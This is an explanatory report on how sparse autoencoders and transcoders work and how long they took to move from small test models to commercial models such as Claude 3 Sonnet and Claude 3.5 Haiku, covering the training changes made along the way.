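# From toy models to frontier models: the time lag and rework in scaling up sparse autoencoders and transcoders

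## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, and how lag and rework are defined

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Researchers usually try a new method first on a small model, which costs little to train and has fewer parts to examine. The models that AI companies sell are far larger, and a method that works on a small model may need further work and a partial redesign before it can be applied to them, or it may fail. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks small enough to understand completely, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

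Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders and transcoders first to small models and then to commercial ones. Both methods re-express a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as a combination of features. There are far more features than activations, but only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing a person can name, such as a language, a city or a kind of programming error.

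### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A transformer, the dominant design for language models, first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and a last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

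Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, so that the vector for "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write in roughly this form:

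$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and say that layers "read from" it and "write to" it. It can hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Because it is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of separate layers, but the inside of an MLP layer is harder to take apart.

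An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights (numbers fixed by training), applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The values between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four for every number in the residual stream. An "activation" is any value that a network computes on a particular input.

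### Neurons with mixed meanings, and superposition

Finding out what makes each neuron activate mostly fails to explain an MLP layer in a language model, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

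The leading explanation is superposition. It starts from the idea that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction. A space of n dimensions can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with n if they only need to be almost at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions can represent more features than it has neurons, and each neuron then helps represent many features.

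Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, which point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, measuring the activation along one of them gives 1.31, because the other adds 0.31. Errors of this size do little harm if features are rarely active together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the number of features stored depended on how rarely they were active. With five features that were always present and only two dimensions, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

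Those networks had artificial inputs. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) came closer to real language in *Sparse Transformer* by training a five-layer model on children's stories. They gave it very wide MLP layers of 8,192 neurons but allowed only eight to be active at once. Its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction error. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the wide layers, and each neuron in the new layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 neurons of the original. So squeezing many sparse features into fewer neurons is enough to produce polysemantic neurons, at least in a model this small.

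Superposition is not the only cause of neurons that respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample without superposition: a model has a single on-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which occurs at a time, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron activates for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it activates for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. How mixed a neuron appears also depends on which of its activations are examined. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent in meaning as those of a transcoder's units. The mixing appears across the neuron's wider range of activity.

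### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, a language model has features that do not line up with its neurons, and researchers have to find their directions from the activations alone. This problem is known as dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple way to approach it. It is a small, separate network trained to reconstruct the language model's activations using only a few of its many units, called latents, at a time. Many papers call the latents "features", but they are part of the SAE, and it takes evidence to show that they match the language model's features.

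An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which adds up one direction per latent in those amounts. For an activation vector x, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define them in essentially these terms:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so latent i is active when x resembles the pattern $w_i$ closely enough. Its direction is $d_i$, and $b_i$ and $b$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

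$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, but *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it leaves small positive values in place, and enough of those would make the description dense again. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, which would leave just as many latents active.

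Two dimensions are enough to check the arithmetic by hand. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use three directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, to stand for colours:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

Red at strength 1/3 exactly rebuilds the activation (1/3, 0), and so does red at strength 1 with green and blue at 2/3 each, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both answers have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty separates them. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.03 for the one-latent answer and 0.23 for the three-latent answer, so the sparse answer has the lower loss. If at most two latents may be active, every activation has exactly one answer. The sparsity assumption fails for a colour that really did contain all three, such as a salmon pink, which would come back as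 dark red.

The encoder has to compute the latents in a single pass. If its three patterns equal the three directions and all constants are zero, the activation (1, 0) gives dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so the latents are 1, 0, 0 and the decoder returns (1, 0). The loss is just the penalty, 0.1. When red and green are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two latents are active, but at half strength, because red and green point partly against each other. The decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35. Doubling the encoder's numbers would fix this case, but the decoder would then return (2, 0) for the first activation. Training can only find a compromise across all the activations it covers.

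A trained SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. For the two activations above, it would be 1.5. A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens.

Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful dictionary learning algorithms partly because it copes with very large datasets, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot read out. Neither reason guarantees that the latents are the model's own features. Classical theorems guarantee this when every activation is an exactly sparse combination of features and the combinations are varied enough, but Levine observes that features in real networks occur together too often to meet those conditions. An SAE may therefore find directions that make the activations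 easy to describe but that the network does not use.

### The transcoder

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model. It gives no account of how a layer turned its input into its output. The transcoder makes one change to address this: it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, where an SAE learns to rebuild the same activations it was given. The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity penalty keep their form. Dunefsky and colleagues write the loss as

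$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and $z_i(x)$ is the activation of its latent i. Once trained, a transcoder can stand in for the MLP layer.

This makes computation easier to trace. Imagine an SAE latent before an MLP layer that is active on Polish surnames, and another after the layer that seems to depend on it. The influence runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its strength changes with the input, and a measurement on one sentence need not hold for the next. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, an earlier latent i adds its direction straight into the residual stream, where a later latent j picks it up. Its direct contribution on a given token is

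$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot w_j)$$

The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for all inputs, and only $z_i(x)$ depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.4 and the surname latent has activation 2, the surname latent contributes 0.8 to the later latent. On a text without Polish surnames it contributes nothing, though the dot product is still 0.4. Influence that travels between tokens through attention needs an extra factor for how strongly one token attends to the other. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, extends the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. It also extends the idea to attribution graphs, which chart the influences among latents on a single prompt.

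A stand-in can still produce the right output through a different computation from the original's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms give the same result. This is rarely possible to check, but Korznikov and colleagues could do so in their sparse model because its MLP outputs are by construction sums of known vectors. They scored how closely the nearest latent matched each known vector, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Transcoders averaged 0.71 and SAEs 0.47. Transcoders still scored higher when their sparsity settings no longer matched the model's, but 0.71 is some way from full recovery, even though the model's layers have almost the same form as a transcoder.

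### Lag

A lag is the time between two named events, each with a date. Both events need to be named because lags of the same length can cover different intervals. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to reach patients. Three estimates agreed on 17 years by coincidence, though each covered a different interval: one ran from original research to use in practice, another from the discovery of a drug to its sale, and the third through successive generations of publications.

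For interpretability methods, the lag usually starts with a toy-scale demonstration, the first published result on a model far smaller than those in commercial use at the time. It usually ends with frontier use, when someone applies the method to an AI company's current production model. Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet qualifies because the model was, in their words, "the exact model in production". A first demonstration on a production model differs from routine use. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar distinction in medicine, dating a treatment's first use outside research separately from its adoption as standard practice.

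Suppose a company publishes a small-model result on 1 March and a production-model result on 1 December, then begins using the method in its regular checks the following June. The lag is nine months to the first demonstration and fifteen to routine use. These figures can differ from the time the work took, because the company may have begun on the large model before March or left the project idle all summer.

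### Rework

Rework is what had to change between the small version of a method and the large one. To identify it, we compare the two versions part by part and assign each part to one of four classes. The cases in the table are invented.

| Class | What happened to the part | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | It is the same at both scales | Both versions use the same formula for the loss |
| Retuned | The mechanism is the same, with new values | The team lowers the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0002 |
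| Replaced | A new mechanism does the same job | The small version loads saved activations from a disk; the large one computes them afresh during training |
| Added | It has no counterpart at small scale | The team builds a filter to remove customers' private data, which the small study's public texts did not contain |

The class of a part does not show how much work the change took. Finding one new value can take dozens of compute-intensive training runs, while swapping one mechanism for another may take an afternoon. The counts also depend on how finely one divides a method. For example, the training procedure can be counted as one replaced part or as five parts, four of which are kept.

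## What the publication dates show about the lags

Anthropic published its sparse autoencoder results for a one-layer model on 4 October 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024, a lag of 230 days, or about seven and a half months. The comparable lag for transcoders, from a paper on GPT-2 to the papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, is 283 days. Both figures depend on which publication counts as the first small-scale result, and each method has more than one candidate.

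### Sparse autoencoders up to October 2023

Researchers had applied dictionary learning to a language model two and a half years before the one-layer paper. On 29 March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues posted *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, which analysed BERT, a 12-layer model from Google. They learned a single dictionary for all twelve layers, using an iterative algorithm rather than the autoencoder that later researchers used. One of their directions activated on "left" as a verb, as in "he left his family". A simple classifier that used only this direction's activation at layer 4 had an F1 score (a standard accuracy measure) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Research on these methods did not move steadily from small models to large ones, since the model Anthropic studied in 2023 had only one layer.

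The later work on sparse autoencoders grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published on 14 September 2022. They suggested dictionary learning as one way to recover features from superposition. Ninety days later, on 13 December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report for the AI safety company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in which they tried this method with a sparse autoencoder. The posting date comes from GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the forum where they posted the report.

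The Conjecture team first made artificial activations by combining 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely. The team then tried a real six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The diagnostic plots looked so different from those for the artificial data that the team could not tell whether the autoencoder had found the right features. Sharkey later called the language model results "underwhelming" and strongly suspected that too little training was the cause. Because the test on the real model was inconclusive, it is debatable whether this work counts as a toy-scale demonstration.

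Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, published clearer results on small language models in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did so on 4 October. Measuring any lag from the first publication instead of the second adds at most 33 days.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The next dated step is in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of short research notes from January. The team had trained sparse autoencoders on an eight-layer model and then on "models with billions of parameters", where it found features that responded to one concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages. The notes give only the month, so they appeared between 89 and 119 days after the one-layer paper. The team did not name the larger models, and asked readers to treat the notes like remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting. The notes do not count as a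 first production result, but they indicate that much of the increase in model size came in the first half of the 230 days. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that sparse autoencoders had reached billion-parameter models by mid-2024. Anthropic had first mentioned this publicly several months earlier.

Templeton and colleagues published the Claude 3 Sonnet results on 21 May 2024. OpenAI published its GPT-4 results on 6 June, 246 days after the one-layer paper. Because that second lag runs from one company's paper to another's, it is weak evidence of how long OpenAI needed. OpenAI reported its GPT-2 and GPT-4 results in the same paper, so a lag calculated from that paper alone would be zero.

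The measured lag can depend on which publication date is used for a single paper. Anthropic published the Claude 3 Sonnet paper on its website in May 2024, but the paper did not appear on the preprint server arXiv until May 2026. Using arXiv dates would give a lag of more than two and a half years for a step that took under eight months.

### Transcoders

The idea behind transcoders appears in the same January 2024 notes, under the title "Predicting Future Activations". Anthropic described three variations. The first predicted the values after an MLP layer's nonlinearity from the values before it. The second predicted the layer's whole output, as transcoders now do. The third, still at a very early stage, did something similar for attention. The two MLP variations produced interpretable features, but the team could not yet say whether these were better or worse than those of an ordinary sparse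 autoencoder.

Dunefsky and colleagues published their GPT-2 paper on 17 June 2024, 138 to 168 days after the January note. Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku on 27 March 2025, 283 days after the GPT-2 paper. Measured from the January note, the lag to Claude 3.5 Haiku is 421 to 451 days. The GPT-2 paper is the better starting point for measuring the lag from a toy-scale demonstration, because the note does not identify the model or include any measurements.

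| Date | Publication | Model studied |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse autoencoders** | | |
| 29 March 2021 | Yun and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers (dictionary learning without an autoencoder) |
| 14 September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Toy networks with artificial inputs |
| 13 December 2022 | Conjecture | Artificial data; a six-layer language model |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Small language models |
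| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer language model |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | An eight-layer model; unnamed models with billions of parameters |
| 21 May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| 6 June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 and GPT-4 |
| **Transcoders** | | |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | Not named |
| 17 June 2024 | Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 |
| 27 March 2025 | *Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

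The two main lags, 230 and 283 days, are close, but they cover different work. The first starts from a model with one layer, while the smallest version of GPT-2 has twelve. By June 2024, anyone scaling up transcoders could also draw on Anthropic's and OpenAI's published work on training very large sparse autoencoders. But the Claude 3.5 Haiku papers introduced a cross-layer design and the attribution graphs built on it, so they required more than a larger transcoder. As with the three estimates of 17 years in medicine, the similarity may well be a coincidence.

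### How the lag changes with the starting point

For sparse autoencoders there are enough dated events to compare several starting points. The figures below are in days.

| Starting point | To the one-layer paper | To Claude 3 Sonnet results | To GPT-4 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning on BERT | 919 | 1,149 | 1,165 |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | 385 | 615 | 631 |
| Conjecture's interim report | 295 | 525 | 541 |
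| One-layer paper | – | 230 | 246 |
| Anthropic's January 2024 notes | – | 111–141 | 127–157 |
| Public release of the model itself | – | 78 | 450 |

The lag for Claude 3 Sonnet ranges from eleven weeks to more than three years, depending on the starting point. After the proposal in *Toy Models of Superposition*, it took 385 days to get a convincing result on a very small, one-layer language model, and another 230 days to get one on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

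The last row of the table, unlike the others, gives the time between a model's release and its maker's publication of an analysis of this kind. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024, and Templeton and colleagues published 78 days later. But the team had already reported features from models with billions of parameters in January, so the 78 days don't measure how long the method took to develop. They may not cover all the work on this model either, because a company can study its own model before releasing it.

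The lag for GPT-4 was far longer by this measure, mainly because the model was older. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and 204 of the 450 days passed before Anthropic published the one-layer paper. If OpenAI had applied the same autoencoders to a model released in the spring of 2024, the lag would have been a few weeks without anyone working faster.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in early November 2024, the wait was nearly five months.

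### The size of the first production models

Neither of Anthropic's first two production results was on its largest model. Templeton and colleagues describe Claude 3 Sonnet as the company's "medium-sized production model". The larger Claude 3 Opus came out on the same day as Sonnet, and the team used it to rate how well a feature's description matched the texts that activated the feature. The other model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the small, fast model in Anthropic's range. GPT-4 was a flagship model, but OpenAI had introduced a newer flagship, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, about three weeks before it published the GPT-4 results.

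*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic evaluations of language models, distinguishes two ways to fall short of the frontier. Temporal lag occurs when researchers test a model that newer ones have overtaken. Tier lag occurs when they test a lesser model although a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, is already available. One of its examples of tier lag is a test of Claude 3 Sonnet when Claude 3 Opus was available. By these definitions, the Claude 3 Sonnet study had a tier lag and the GPT-4 study had a temporal lag.

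The 230 days are the time to a first result on one current production model, Sonnet. The lag to the largest model on sale, Opus, was longer, but the paper contains no sparse autoencoder results for Opus, so its date doesn't show how much longer. The first result was also partial, because the autoencoders covered one layer of Sonnet.

### Work before and between publications

Publication comes some time after a result, and the delay need not be the same for the small model and the large one. Suppose a team waits *a* days between getting its small-model result and publishing it, and *b* days for the large-model result. Then

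$$\text{time between the results} = \text{publication lag} + a - b$$

If two papers came out 230 days apart, and the first team had waited 90 days to publish its result and the second 30, the results themselves would be 290 days apart. If the waits were swapped, the results would be 170 days apart. If both teams waited equally long, the publication lag would equal the time between the results.

Anthropic has not published its values of *a* and *b*, but a delay of a few months is realistic. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Minor sparse coding update*, ten informal slides that followed their interim report, on 30 April 2023. They note that they did the work mainly in January and February, two to four months earlier. A long paper with many authors could easily take longer.

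Anthropic's team was working with sparse autoencoders well before the one-layer paper came out in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues write that since *Toy Models of Superposition* they had explored three routes: building models without superposition, dictionary learning, and a mixture of the two. Trenton Bricken had reproduced Conjecture's result on artificial data by 2 June 2023, when *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* appeared. He therefore did so at least 124 days before the one-layer paper, though this does not establish when the team obtained the one-layer result.

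Anthropic published one part of this early work only after the paper it led to. In its January 2024 notes, Anthropic explained that its dictionary learning research began with tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. The team expected these to be easier than language models. It found features that looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit, but no clear sign that these were the network's true features. Good reconstructions needed either an enormous number of features or many active at once. The team eventually gave up on the digits and turned to language models. A chronology based only on the main papers would omit this work and make the route to the one-layer model look more direct than it was.

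Early publication can also change the measured lag. Conjecture had a policy at the time of releasing quick, rough results, and Sharkey later guessed that the interim report had brought research on superposition forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. If so, the results on Claude 3 Sonnet may have arrived sooner because of the report. But the lag measured from December 2022 is longer than it would be if Conjecture had waited to publish until the work was finished.

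The small and large experiments also overlapped, so the 230 days do not measure how long Anthropic spent on large models after finishing with small ones. In February 2024, after announcing features from billion-parameter models, Anthropic's team was still comparing one-layer models with larger ones. It reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its research website, that one remedy for dead latents helped a lot on one-layer models but had made little difference in first experiments on larger models. In an April post on the same site, it recommended using trends from smaller experiments to choose settings for expensive runs.

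### Two methods that succeeded

The 230 days also reflect how much effort went into the work. Templeton and colleagues write that scaling sparse autoencoders had been "a major priority" for their team since the one-layer paper. They also worked at the company that owned the model, so they had access to activations that outside researchers cannot get for a closed commercial model. A method with lower priority, or one that outsiders developed, could take much longer to make the same step even if it were no harder technically.

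Two methods are a very small sample, and these two are not independent, because they share most of their design and Anthropic got the first production result with each.

The bigger problem is selection bias. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are in the chronology because someone got them to work on a production model. A method that never gets that far has no end date, so the average lag excludes it. If researchers published five methods on small models on the same day, two might reach a production model after eight and nine months while the other three never did. The average lag would be eight and a half months, but someone choosing one of the five at random on the first day would have had a 60% chance of picking a method that never reached a production model.

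The routes that Anthropic explored after *Toy Models of Superposition* are an example of this. The team concluded that training models without superposition, which had seemed the cleanest solution, was not viable. It also found that standard dictionary learning methods had serious problems with overfitting, as they fitted the training activations too closely. The sparse autoencoder was the option eventually applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, 615 days after the original proposal. The discarded options started at about the same time and have no lag to report, so 230 and 283 days are best taken as examples of how fast the step can go when it succeeds, not as estimates of how long the next method will need.

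### Attempts to measure such lags systematically

No study appears to have measured the lag from small-scale to production models across interpretability methods. The nearest work covers the field's size and gaps in understanding. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three publication venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. Barez and colleagues define an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, but this gap is not measured in time.

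*Frontier Lag* comes closest in method. Gringras and Salahshoor started from 112,303 academic database records dated from 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using a capability index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The study covers the models academics test and measures the gap in capability points instead of months, so its result cannot be converted into a lag for interpretability methods.

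Their audit shows how much such a measurement depends on knowing when the work took place. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing, and they had to estimate it for many of the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the overall figure. The missing dates may not explain the whole difference, because papers that report their dates may also differ in other ways, such as choosing models more carefully.

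## Anthropic's sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic used the same basic sparse autoencoder on its one-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, but changed much else about its method in the seven and a half months between the two papers. The team's monthly notes from January to April 2024 give dates and reasons for many of the changes and describe some ideas that it tried and dropped.

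### The 2023 recipe

Bricken and colleagues studied a model whose single MLP layer had 512 neurons. Autoencoders for such a small model take little compute to train, so the team could run many experiments. The model's output is also close to a linear function of the layer's activations, so the team could estimate a latent's effect on the predicted tokens directly from the weights.

To collect training data, the researchers ran the model on 40 million passages of text, recorded the neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. Each autoencoder trained on about 8 billion of them, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each, without repeating any. The smallest autoencoder had 512 latents, one per neuron, and the largest had 131,072. Most of the detailed analysis covers one with 4,096 latents.

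The sparsity penalty was an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Each latent's decoder direction (a column of the decoder's weight matrix) had to have length 1. At first the team reset the lengths after each training step, but this interfered with the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The team then lowered the loss slightly by removing the part of each adjustment that would have changed a column's length.

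The recipe also had a pre-encoder bias: the autoencoder subtracted the decoder's constant b from the activation before encoding it.

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot (x - b) + b_i)$$

The team added this because autoencoders without it had done badly on toy problems.

The last technique was resampling, which restarted dead latents. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, the team identified the latents that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. For each one, it picked an input with probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss on it, which favored badly reconstructed inputs. It pointed the latent's encoder and decoder weights at that input, keeping the encoder weights small so that the latent would activate only weakly at first. Resampling gave more interpretable latents and a lower loss, but it also caused sudden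 jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail.

Bricken and colleagues added these parts at different times and did not test each one separately. They offered "intuition and anecdotal evidence" for most of them, so although the 2023 recipe worked as a whole, some parts may have been unnecessary.

### Findings on the one-layer model

One latent activated on text in Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar behavior responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. When the team held a latent at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latent's apparent meaning, so the latents affected the output as well as responding to the input.

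To check more typical latents, one author scored a random set of latents and neurons for interpretability, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the scorer could not guess what the typical neuron represented. This comparison rests on one person's judgement of 162 latents and neurons.

The team also had Claude 2 write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activity on new text. Latents again scored much higher than neurons. But when the team trained an autoencoder on a model whose weights had been shuffled, erasing what it had learned, the latents had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe. The real model's latents did better in human scoring. A latent can therefore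 get a high automated score just because it is simple.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer provides. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They consider such percentages overestimates, because removing a layer entirely does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison.

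Larger autoencoders also divided concepts more finely, which the team called feature splitting. With 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, including one for base64 strings that encode readable text. An autoencoder trained on a second model, which had a different random start, found similar latents. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

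Neel Nanda, an outside commentator on the paper, reproduced its core results on another one-layer model. But more than half of Nanda's latents activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights. On one input, 95% of them activated together. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar "ultralow density" group and left it out of their analysis because almost none of it was interpretable.

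The team expected compute to be a major obstacle to scaling up. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would have a million latents. Each latent would need 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, which gives the autoencoder 20 billion weights in total. Many features would also be rare, so the autoencoder might need to train on a large part of the language model's own training text. The team thought the autoencoder could plausibly take more compute to train than the language model.

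### Freeing the decoder's length

In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic described a new training recipe. It said the most important change was probably that the decoder's columns could now have any length, with the penalty on each latent equal to its activation multiplied by the length of its column.

Dropping the length rule alone would not have worked, because training could then shrink the plain L1 penalty while keeping the latents active. Suppose a latent has activation 2 and a column of length 1, so it adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction and its penalty is 2λ. If training makes the activation ten times smaller and the column ten times longer, the latent still adds the same vector, because 0.2 × 10 = 2, but the penalty falls to 0.2λ. Repeating the change lowers the penalty to 0.02λ, again without changing the vector.

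The 2023 recipe closed this loophole by fixing the length at 1, whereas the new penalty multiplies by the length. The penalty is therefore the same for the original latent (2 × 1 × λ) and the rescaled one (0.2 × 10 × λ).

The two versions can represent the same autoencoders at the same penalty, and the team converted its finished autoencoders back to columns of length 1 for analysis without changing their output. The improvement must therefore have come from how training proceeded. A likely reason is that the optimiser could now adjust every weight freely, without the correction that the length rule had required. Templeton and colleagues credit the idea to Trenton Bricken, who first tried it on a related problem.

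The April recipe included several smaller changes:

- The pre-encoder bias was gone. An ordinary encoder bias can do the same job, because $w_i \cdot (x - b) + b_i$ equals $w_i \cdot x$ plus a constant.
- The team multiplied all of a model's activations by a single number, chosen so that their average length equalled the square root of the number of dimensions. Without this, doubling the activations would quadruple the squared error but only double the penalty, and the same λ would mean something different on each model.
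- λ started at zero and rose to its full value over the first 5% of training.
- The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell to zero over the last 20%. In 2023 the team had found no benefit from lowering it during training.
- Each latent's encoder weights started out equal to its decoder column.

With 131,072 latents on a one-layer model and λ at its default of 5, the new recipe recovered 96.4% of the MLP layer's contribution with about 39 latents active per token. The old recipe recovered 94.5% with the same number of latents in 2023, but the two results are only loosely comparable because the penalties differ. Anthropic reported that at large sizes the old recipe often gave a higher loss, many dead latents, or many nearly identical latents.

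Again, the team had not tested every decision separately. It had worked only on lowering the loss, which it acknowledged was not the real goal.

### Dead latents

A dead latent uses memory and computation but contributes nothing, and it cannot easily recover. The input to its ReLU is negative for every activation vector, so its output is zero and stays zero after any small change to its weights. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero and gives no direction for updating them.

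In the 4,096-latent autoencoder of 2023, resampling kept the number of dead latents down to 168, or 4%, with another 292 in the ultralow density group. But the proportion of dead latents grew with the size of the autoencoder, and by January 2024 Anthropic was reporting that very large ones could easily have more than half their latents dead, even with resampling.

The January notes introduced a replacement called ghost gradients, or "ghost grads". It gives dead latents an artificial training signal in five steps:

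1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the error, the part of the activation that it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again using only the latents that have been inactive for two million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. An exponential is always positive and always slopes upwards, so even a dead latent now has an output and can receive a signal.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the error.
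4. Measure how far this output is from the error.
5. Scale that figure to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The extra term pushes dead latents towards whatever the live ones are missing. The resulting autoencoders had very few dead latents, often none, and did at least as well as those trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation for an autoencoder of a given size, but they could still reduce the computation needed for a given number of live latents. If 60% of a million latents would otherwise die, 400,000 remain. Training an autoencoder with 400,000 latents, all alive, using ghost gradients would take about as much computation as training an ordinary one with 800,000, which is less than a million would need.

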